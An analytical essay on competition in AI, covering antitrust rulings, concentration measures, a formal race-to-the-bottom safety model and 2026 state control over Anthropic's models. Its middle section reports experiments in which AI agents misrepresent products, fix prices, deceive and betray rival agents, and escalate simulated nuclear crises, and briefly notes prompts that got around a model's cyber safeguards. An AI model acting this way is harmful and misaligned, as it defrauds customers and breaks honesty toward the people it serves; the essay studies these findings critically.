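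Boasberg left open whether Meta had been a monopolist in earlier years, because the FTC had to prove that it was one now. The case had taken five years, and his 2021 and 2022 opinions on whether to dismiss it had not mentioned TikTok. An AI market could change radically several times during a lawsuit that long. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

### Search, chatbots and coding agents

Judge Amit Mehta of the same court had to decide how chatbots relate to search. In 2024 he found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in general search by paying billions to be the default search engine on phones and in browsers. When he considered remedies, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), chatbots had become central to the case. Tens of millions of people were using them to look for information they used to find through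 search engines. Mehta nevertheless thought chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines, so Google remained dominant.

Judge Mehta's remedies reach beyond the market in which Google broke the law. Google may not make exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser, Assistant or Gemini chatbot app, and it must share some search data with qualified competitors. But it keeps Chrome and may keep paying for placement. FGS Global's *Judge's Remedies Decision in Google Search*, a consultancy's summary, quotes him as barring Google from using the "same anticompetitive playbook" for generative AI. The final judgment followed on 5 December 2025 and runs for six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed soon afterwards.

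Mehta treated chatbots as a market that Google might capture next, which justified extending the ban on exclusive deals. He also treated their developers as strong future competitors in search, which helped justify letting Google's payments continue. Tech Policy Press' *Decision in US vs. Google Gets it Wrong on Generative AI* objects that none of these developers has a customer base close to Google's, and that Mehta overlooked Google's cloud infrastructure. The objection has some force, because a person who gives up Google's search engine for Gemini is still Google's customer. A shift from search to chatbots therefore may not weaken Google.

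No court has applied the 5 percent test to coding agents, but they would probably count as a market of their own. For a programmer who pays $200 a month for an agent, a 5 percent increase is $10, much less than an hour of the programmer's time is worth. If one firm owned every coding agent and raised prices that much, few users would go back to writing all their code by hand. One company's agent would probably not be a separate market, because users could switch to another company's. The market might be narrower for businesses, though, if they are as tied to Anthropic's tool as PitchBook's analysts believe.

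Present prices make the test hard to use. In a price war, the test can make a market look narrower than it is. If a chatbot costs $20 but developers would need to charge $40 to cover all their costs, customers might accept $21 and still leave in large numbers at $40. Lawyers call the reverse problem the Cellophane fallacy. A monopolist that already charges too much loses customers if it raises the price further, so it appears to have many rivals.

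The number of developers competing in a market also depends on whether the market includes older models. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that the market for frontier models is only part of the market for advanced AI. Only three or four companies compete at the frontier, but many others offer models about six months behind it. A hospital that wants to summarise letters can use one of the older models, so all of these companies compete for its business. A firm that must fix flaws in its software before attackers find them may not be able to wait six months. A court could reasonably put the two customers in different markets.

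Goldstein and Salib conclude that AI is not a natural monopoly and that some market power may be useful, because the prospect of profit encourages investment in innovation. They leave chips and cloud services out of their analysis and admit that this excludes arguments about vertical integration. Their conclusion depends on that exclusion, much as the FTC's case depended on leaving out TikTok, because a developer with many competitors in models may still have only one possible supplier of something it needs.

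### One industry, several index values

Measured concentration can differ roughly tenfold depending on whether AI models are counted by developer or by country. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the concentration index to each stage of AI production. In Akimitsu's data, the index for frontier models is about 490 by developer in 2025 and about 5,539 by country in 2026. Only the second figure exceeds the threshold for a highly concentrated market, and it is about three times that threshold.

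These two figures are for different years, and the 2026 figure rests on only 23 models released by July. But Akimitsu also reports that Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models of 2025 and American ones 68. Squaring and adding those shares gives a country index of at least 4,039 for the same year as the developer index, so the gap is still about eightfold. The same calculation can be applied to usage on OpenRouter, where Chinese developers had about 66 percent in July 2026 and American ones 33 percent. The last column of the table below divides 10,000 by the index to give the number of equal competitors that would produce the same value.

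| What is counted | Grouped by | Index | Equal competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025 | Developer | about 490 | 20 |
| Frontier models released in 2025 | Country | about 4,050 | 2.5 |
| Frontier models released in January–July 2026 | Country | about 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Use on OpenRouter, July 2026 | Provider | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Use on OpenRouter, July 2026 | Country | about 5,450 | 1.8 |
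| Advanced packaging of AI chips | Company | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Company | about 10,000 | 1 |

The figures for released models do not measure sales or capability. A laboratory that publishes ten small models counts ten times as much as one that publishes a single flagship model, which probably makes the industry look less concentrated than it is.

Grouping laboratories by country treats all the American ones as one competitor. That makes little sense to a customer, since OpenAI and Anthropic undercut each other's prices, but more sense to a government that expects to be able to direct its own laboratories or fears that another government can direct theirs. Akimitsu is more worried about the last two rows and about minerals such as gallium, almost all of which comes from China. Competition authorities can do little about either, because the companies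 and refineries are mostly abroad or under state control.

### The nation as rival

Counting by country makes AI look like a contest between two sides, and harming a rival is most attractive in a two-sided contest. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race can do damage even if nobody is racing. It makes careful deliberation look like falling behind and cooperation look naive, and it may start a real one. A real race would increase the pressure to cut corners on safety and the risk of armed conflict, and the winner could have far too much power over everyone else.

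The United States has acted before on a race it had largely imagined. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was well ahead. Kennedy's administration greatly enlarged the American missile force anyway, and the Soviet Union later built up its own.

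The present rivalry may still be real. American and Chinese laboratories are close in capability, and a government's refusal to discuss that would not change it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue more convincingly that a government can take a competitor seriously without treating every gain by the other side as its own loss. They wanted researchers and governments to present AI as a shared project that benefits everyone, which was easier to argue for in 2018 than it is now.

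In July 2026 the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, a policy that resembles plan B. American start-ups would lose a cheap supplier, and Chinese developers would lose customers and influence. An official who cares mainly about the lead over China may consider the ban worthwhile, but a start-up that regards OpenAI as its rival will consider it harmful, because the start-up would have to rely more on American developers.

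### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how hostility between teams could lead them to neglect safety. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

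A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Here e is *enmity*, which works much like the weight w in a relative payoff. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and another team's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Without hating its rivals, a team could have good reason to set enmity, e, close to 1 if it expected the winner to dominate everyone else. Fear of concentrated power can therefore make a race more dangerous, even among people who would be happy to see their rivals succeed at something less important.

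The range μ measures how much capability outweighs corner-cutting. Giving up all precautions makes up for only a tenth of the range in capability if μ is 10, but for the whole range if μ is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

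- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so it gains εse/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now less likely to work, so it loses ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if μ is at least en. Take μ = 1. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose complete safety. If enmity rises to 1, they choose 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50 percent. Five teams with an enmity of 1 choose 0.2, and the chance of a disaster is 80 percent.

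Now let each team know its own capability x but not the others'. A weak team has little chance of winning without taking risks, so it takes more of them. The safety level becomes

s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with capability 0.8 chooses 0.4, and a team with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2. The more capable team still wins, which limits the damage.

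If everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry only about the runner-up. Let s be the leader's safety level, Δ its lead in capability and e the level of enmity. To overtake, the runner-up has to choose a safety level below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth just under s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the runner-up to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. Halving the enmity doubles that to 0.4.

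The formulas give these chances of a disaster for μ = 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In every column, teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues summarise this as more knowledge meaning more danger, but they discuss exceptions in the table. At the lower level of enmity, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, because a leader that can see it is well ahead has room to be careful. Leading laboratories today publish their test results, but Δ is small, so the leader has little room for precautions.

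More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of a disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

When nobody knows any team's capability, enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) affect safety only through their product. Two states with an enmity of 1 choose the same safety level as five companies with an enmity of 0.4, since both products are 2. Recasting the contest as one between nations might therefore leave safety unchanged if it replaced five mildly hostile teams with two very hostile ones. But talk of a national race does not merge a country's laboratories. If it raised enmity from 0.4 to 1 among five separate teams, the safety level would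 fall from 0.5 to 0.2. This is only a rough guide, because the model assumes that each team feels the same enmity towards all the others.

The model leaves out much that could make a real race safer. In the model, precautions always slow a team down, whereas real customers may pay more for a reliable system. The model also has only one race with one winner, so nobody learns from a smaller accident along the way, and no government can punish a careless team. The percentages are therefore not forecasts. But the argument about enmity does not depend on the exact numbers, because a team that cares less about who wins has less reason to take a risk to be first.

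Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging teams, but competition law makes merging difficult. A merger between two of five equally large developers would raise the concentration index by 800 points, enough for American agencies to presume that the merger was harmful. In their model, when enmity is 1 and nobody knows any team's capability, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of a disaster from 80 to 75 percent. A merger could both reduce this risk and harm the merged company's customers, which is the agencies' concern. Neither the index nor the model shows what a winner would do with its power.

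### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

A company can also promise in advance to stop treating a rival as a rival. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

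In the race model, keeping the promise removes a team. If there were only two teams, the remaining one would have no reason to skimp on safety. If there were five, one company that kept the promise would achieve only the modest reduction from 80 to 75 percent, unless others followed. Its help could also widen the leader's lead, which allows more safety where capabilities are public. The promise would make the race safer by concentrating capability in one project, so it matters a great deal whether that project deserves trust.

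OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter names no outside judge of whether a project is value-aligned or how likely it is to succeed, so OpenAI decides both. When the leading laboratories are weeks apart, each can sincerely believe that it will get there first, and the promise never takes effect.

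OpenAI once presented the clause as a real constraint. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists it, with the cap on investors' returns, among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement.

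In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI that do not include the Charter's promise to assist. He expected periods when the company would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI could collaborate in this way and still compete, and Altman did not specify what would trigger the collaboration. Euronews (2026) took the change to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman did not mention the Charter, so he neither repealed the promise nor renewed it. By June, OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) described the five principles as the guide to the company's work.

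Altman has a commercial interest in dropping the old promise to assist the leading project, but he also has a reason to distrust it. In a blog post that Euronews quotes, he compares AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and he wants "no one to have the ring". Assisting the leading project would give it that power. But if OpenAI takes the lead, sharing access to its models does not solve the problem, because a company that can withdraw access still controls them.

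Court rulings on who is a rival have more force than company announcements. Google faces penalties if it makes the exclusive deals that Mehta banned, even if it disagrees with his view of chatbots. However, his order binds only Google, and only for six years. Contractual bans on competing use can bind customers, but the seller writes them. OpenAI's promise bound the company only as long as its leaders wanted to keep it. OpenAI could have made the promise firmer by signing an agreement with named laboratories and letting an outside evaluator decide when the trigger had been met. Competition authorities would have wanted to examine such an agreement, because it would have committed one developer to leave the market in another's favour.

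## What AI systems do when told to beat a rival

A company that has decided who its rival is can leave the competing to an AI system. The system may then do things the company never wanted, because three things can differ:

- The owner's *goal* is what the owner wants to happen. A shopkeeper may want higher profits for many years, without breaking the law.
- The *objective* is what people tell or train the system to achieve. The shopkeeper may write "maximise profit" in the prompt (the text instructions the system works from), or a developer may train the system to write whatever customers choose most often.
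- The *behaviour* is what the system does. It may write clearer product descriptions, invent features the products lack, or agree with the shop next door to charge more.

To show that a definition of rivals changes a system's behaviour, a researcher would have to change only that definition. For example, the researcher could tell one group of agents to earn as much as possible and another to earn more than a named competitor, using the same model and market for both. The result should hold for several models and wordings. The agents also need a way to do well without harming anyone, because otherwise the harm shows only that they can play the game they were given. None of the experiments below meets all these conditions, though each tests part of how a goal leads to behaviour.

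### Training on what an audience likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles, with two versions for each product, candidate or article. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then simulated 20 people with different biographies, each of whom chose a version. El and Zou trained the model on the version most of them chose. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of both versions.

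The models had instructions to stick to the facts. The sales prompt, for example, specified a pitch "staying true to the provided description". But the training rewarded only the audience's choice, so it could conflict with those instructions.

El and Zou then tested each trained model against its untrained version on new products, candidates and articles, and had GPT-4o check the messages for problems. In the table, a gain of 6 points means the trained model won 56 percent of the time.

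| Task | Model and training | Gain in win rate (points) | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, preferred versions only | 6.3 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen, preferred versions only | 0.1 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
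| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Problems became more frequent in 18 of the 20 comparisons in the main experiment, though most of the increases were small in absolute terms. The paper's abstract makes one increase look larger than it was by pairing a 6.3 percent rise in sales from one version of Llama with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing from another version, which was trained differently. The version with the sales increase misrepresented products only 5.7 percent more often, which is less than the variation between repeated checks. The abstract's election figures similarly combine Llama's vote results with Qwen's disinformation results.

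"Disinformation" here means any number or quantitative claim that is missing from the source text. One news post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, which is a factual error but much less serious than a propaganda campaign. A sales pitch was more clearly deceptive because it described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material.

Qwen's misrepresentations increased by more than half while its sales hardly changed, so the misrepresentations did not gain it customers. Perhaps any training on its own sales pitches would have made the model less accurate. El and Zou could have checked this by training another copy on randomly chosen pitches, but they did not.

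The simulated customers could not look anything up and never had to use the product. El and Zou therefore also asked real people about Llama's sales pitches. The respondents preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, which is close to the simulated gain. But only 38 people made those choices, so treating each choice as independent overstates the certainty of the result. The survey also does not show that people preferred the pitches because of the false claims.

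A second simulated audience was described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of a biography. With this audience, problems increased in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populist language still rose by almost a fifth on average, but disinformation in the election task did not rise. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that rewarding popularity can weaken the effect of an instruction to be truthful, though how much depends heavily on the model and the audience.

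### High prices without an agreement

In El and Zou's tasks, one message could win only if another lost, but two companies that set prices can both gain at their customers' expense. Economists already knew that simple learning programs could end up charging more than competing firms normally would. But those programs needed long and costly training, and a competitor could easily exploit them.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit for up to 100 past rounds, along with its notes from the previous round. The agents could not send messages and were not told that the competitor was a computer. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit, and the prompt did not suggest cooperating with anyone.

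In the main version, a product costs $1 to supply and the first agent's sales at prices p₁ and p₂ are

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1),

where the 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither. Its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The formula gives the following profits for a single round:

| Prices | First agent's profit | Second agent's profit |
|---|---|---|
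| Both charge $1.47 | $22.2 | $22.2 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $33.7 | $33.7 |
| The first charges $1.65, the second $1.92 | $41.0 | $19.7 |

If both agents charge about $1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. One company that owned both products would charge about $1.92. If both agents charge $1.92, either can earn an extra $7.3 by cutting its price to $1.65 for one round. But if the other agent retaliates and both end up at $1.47, each earns $11.5 less in every later round than it would have at $1.92. An agent that expects retaliation therefore has good reason to keep its price high.

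Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts that differed only in a few lines. In one, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. In the other, they mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales, and encouraged the agent to explore risky strategies. With the first prompt, the agents together earned almost as much as a monopolist would. The average price was lower with the second prompt, at $1.69, but still well above the competitive level.

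Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. They went back to early rounds of finished games, replaced an agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war, and let it set its price again. Prices rose by about 4 cents on average. Plans to undercut the competitor lowered prices by about the same amount. Both effects are small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' own plans mentioned price wars. Concern about price wars is probably one of several causes of the high prices.

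Telling an agent to prefer early profits to later ones made almost no difference in this experiment, and the average price was $1.685. The instruction should have made the agent more likely to undercut, because later retaliation would count for less. Prices also stayed high when demand varied randomly or one product was better than the other.

The problem persists with better models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the prompt that stressed profitability. The average price was $1.79, about 70 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They caution that they studied only one time horizon and that their market is simple. Real companies face changing costs, new competitors and customers who remember being overcharged.

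When one agent had the profitability prompt and the other had the undercutting prompt, the undercutting agent set lower prices and earned more. A company therefore has some incentive to choose the undercutting prompt, which could weaken the collusion. Both agents still charged more than the competitive price.

Agents can also avoid competing by selling different things. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to supply, and they divided the market among themselves. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) looks at how to prevent such collusion, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) looks at markets in which companies use different models.

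A shopkeeper could use such an agent in good faith. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, the answer was no. Competition law is also much better at punishing agreements than high prices that arise without one. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Department of Justice, warning companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance". But both the shopkeeper and an investigator might find nothing suspicious in the prompt.

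### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI, has a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, choosing stock, negotiating with suppliers and setting prices. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score is its average result over five of these year-long runs. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can talk to their competitors.

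Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started the basic test with $500 and finished with just over $8,000 on average, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to Futurism. In the Arena, Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel with its competitors. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which a model could take as permission for almost anything. Anthropic acknowledged in its system card, the safety report it published with the model, that in a test with several agents and a single narrow goal, Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive the other agents.

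In a later Arena test, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and emailed each other under pseudonyms. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that all three agents bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

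Suppose 99 customers always buy the cheapest drink and split evenly among the three machines when prices are equal. At $2.15, each machine sells 33 bottles and makes $21.45. If only Sol drops to $2.14, it sells all 99 and makes $63.36, until the others notice. Sol's proposal would have raised prices for customers, but its betrayal harmed the other sellers and saved customers a cent a bottle.

Despite Sol's betrayal, Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Each agent was scored only on its own money, so harming a competitor helped only if it brought in more customers or cheaper supplies.

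Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that misconduct was more pronounced in the Arena than in the basic test. The difference may not be due to competition alone, because the Arena adds both competitors and a way to email them, while an agent alone in the basic test has no competitor to fix prices with. A version with competitors but no email would help separate the two effects.

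The models also knew that they were in a simulation. They might behave differently with real customers, just as a person who lies in a board game may be honest at work. Andon Labs' co-founder doubts that models separate games from real situations as reliably as people do. The Arena results cannot settle this because they involved no real customers.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Governments may want AI advice in high-stakes contests. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played one of the games against a copy of itself. In each turn, both leaders announced an intention, which could be a lie, and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of escalating by accident, and the opponent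 could not tell that the escalation was accidental.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it chose tactical nuclear use or a more severe option | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

The win counts exclude games in which a model played a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident, when the simulation escalated a less severe choice. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

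Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. His count seems to include every option at or above that level on the list, and two of the more severe options are threats against cities, not strikes, so actual use may have been somewhat less common. Still, no model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, in 6.9 percent of choices.

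The rules of the game explain part of this. The side that chose the more severe action took territory from the other in proportion to the difference in severity, so a leader who made a concession while the opponent did not would automatically lose territory. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers behind them, though they could see how the territory changed after each turn.

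Payne's scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate. In another, the side that controlled more territory at the deadline would win everything. A model that escalates under such instructions may be following the story closely. The games included no settlement that would have made both sides better off than fighting, so they cannot show whether the models would have rejected one.

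Payne answers the related criticism that the Cold War setting steered the models by noting that each model played both sides and that they behaved very differently with the same information. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended after seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that models differ, but it does not show how any of them would behave in a game that rewarded compromise.

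Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. In open-ended games, it escalated little and lost every one it played against another model. In games with a known final turn, it escalated sharply and won most of them. In one game it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then chose several tactical nuclear strikes on the nineteenth. Payne suspects its training to please human raters made it cautious, but he grants nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The deadlines were also part of different scenarios, so his games do not completely separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario.

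Payne's study had no human group for comparison. He cites earlier work by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. As Payne summarises it, the models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. With only 21 games and such sensitivity to framing, Payne's percentages are a poor guide to how often a real adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. They do show that a model can go from very restrained to very aggressive without any change in its training.

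### Why some systems harm rivals and others collude

Much of the difference between these results comes from what the score rewarded.

| Experiment | What raised the score | Could both sides gain? | Who bore the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Winning an audience's choice | No | The audience |
| Fish and colleagues | The agent's own profit | Yes | Customers |
| Vending-Bench Arena | The agent's own bank balance | Yes | Customers, and sellers who kept to the agreement |
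| Payne | Territory taken from the opponent | No | The opponent |

Systems colluded when both sides could profit, and fought or deceived when only one could win. People who design products and policies choose what to reward, so they have more influence over this behavior than the word "rival" in a prompt might suggest. Behavior also depends on the model. In a 2025 study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, models made almost 32,000 decisions in a game in which players cooperate or exploit each other. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when they lost heavily by doing so.

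Telling an agent to beat its competitor might help customers in some markets. Suppose an agent in the pricing experiment cares only about how much more it earns than its competitor, which is a relative payoff with a weight of 1. The difference is zero if both charge the monopoly price, and also zero if both charge the competitive price. If the agent cuts its price from the monopoly level to $1.65, the difference is $21.3 in its favour. It would therefore undercut immediately, and would have nothing to lose from the price war that followed. Fish and colleagues did not test such an instruction, so this prediction rests only on arithmetic. The same instruction would be much more dangerous if the agent could also sabotage the competitor's computers.

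### Systems that rivals cannot punish

The pricing agents in these experiments had to account for retaliation, and Sol's competitors could lower their own prices in response. A closed system far more capable than all others might not need to share a market, because no rival could punish it for taking everything. Collusion among today's models is therefore weak evidence that a much stronger one would leave its competitors alone. There is also no direct evidence that it would destroy them, because none of these experiments gave one side an overwhelming advantage.

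The developer's good intentions would be a poor guide to how such a system behaves. An owner can sincerely want honest sales while the training rewards invented details, as in El and Zou's experiment. Testing the system once would not be enough either. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's open-ended games would have considered it the safest of the three models, perhaps too timid to be useful. A serious test would vary the deadline, the competitors, how they can communicate and the wording of the instructions.

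Outside researchers could run these experiments because they had access to the models. El and Zou could also choose the training objective because the weights of Qwen and Llama are public. When they tried to train the closed GPT-4o mini on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks. That safeguard limits what customers can do with OpenAI's models, but outsiders can't learn from it what OpenAI rewards in its own training. If a developer used an unreleased model to compete with other companies, outsiders could not test the model or read its instructions.

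None of the experiments shows an AI system seeking power that nobody asked it to seek. In every case, people set a score, and the systems found ways to raise it that those people might not have approved of. The experiments also provide little evidence of how often this would happen outside a simulation, where customers complain and courts can impose fines. The most useful missing test would be fairly cheap to run. A developer could put the same agents in the same market, tell some to earn as much as possible and others to earn more than a named competitor, and publish how often each group lied, colluded or did damage.

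## Forms of state control over AI

A government can influence what an AI system does without training one itself. It can buy a developer, give it orders, forbid it to release a model, or become a customer it depends on. *State control* is a government's power over an AI system by any of these means. American officials used or discussed most of them in 2026, and they treated one company that wanted to sell to them more harshly than any other.

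### Ownership, orders, vetoes and purchases

*Ownership* gives a government shareholder rights. With a majority of the votes, it can appoint the directors and through them decide which models the company trains, who may use them and whether to publish their weights. A small stake without votes gives it only a financial return.

An *order* obliges a developer to do something, such as supplying a model to the army. The Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, lets the US president make companies put government contracts ahead of others. It is doubtful whether that law could force a developer to train a model it does not want to make.

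A *veto* lets the government forbid actions such as a release, an export or a particular use, but does not let it make the developer build anything. With *purchases*, the government pays for the terms it wants, and the developer can turn down the contract.

| Form | What a government can do with a model | Whether the developer can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership | Decide on training, release and use, and take the weights | No, though its staff can resign |
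| Order | Demand access or work | Only by winning in court or breaking the law |
| Veto | Stop a release, an export or a use | It cannot go ahead, but it owes nothing else |
| Purchases | Get the terms it pays for | Yes, if it gives up the sale |

The last two rows describe each form on its own. A veto works like an order if the government will lift it only in return for something. If a customer can also tell other companies to stop buying, turning down its contract costs far more than the contract was worth.

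### The export directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was for the public. Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, went to around 50 organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

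The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers who had found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards. Given these prompts, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an interest in the result, tested other models and found that weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code.

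The government's side is harder to judge because it has explained little. Under Secretary Kessler, whose bureau administers export controls, told members of Congress that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global. He would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the decision. Any such call would look awkward whatever its motive, because Amazon is an investor in Anthropic as well as its supplier and competitor.

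*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two provisions Commerce relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence when its product might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce applied the second provision to all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

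It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user in Toronto sends a question and gets an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's computers. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

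Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that access to a model could count as an export because foreigners can extract the model's abilities by distillation. The essay finds little support for this in the regulations. They do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code (the form a computer runs) as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the directive on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

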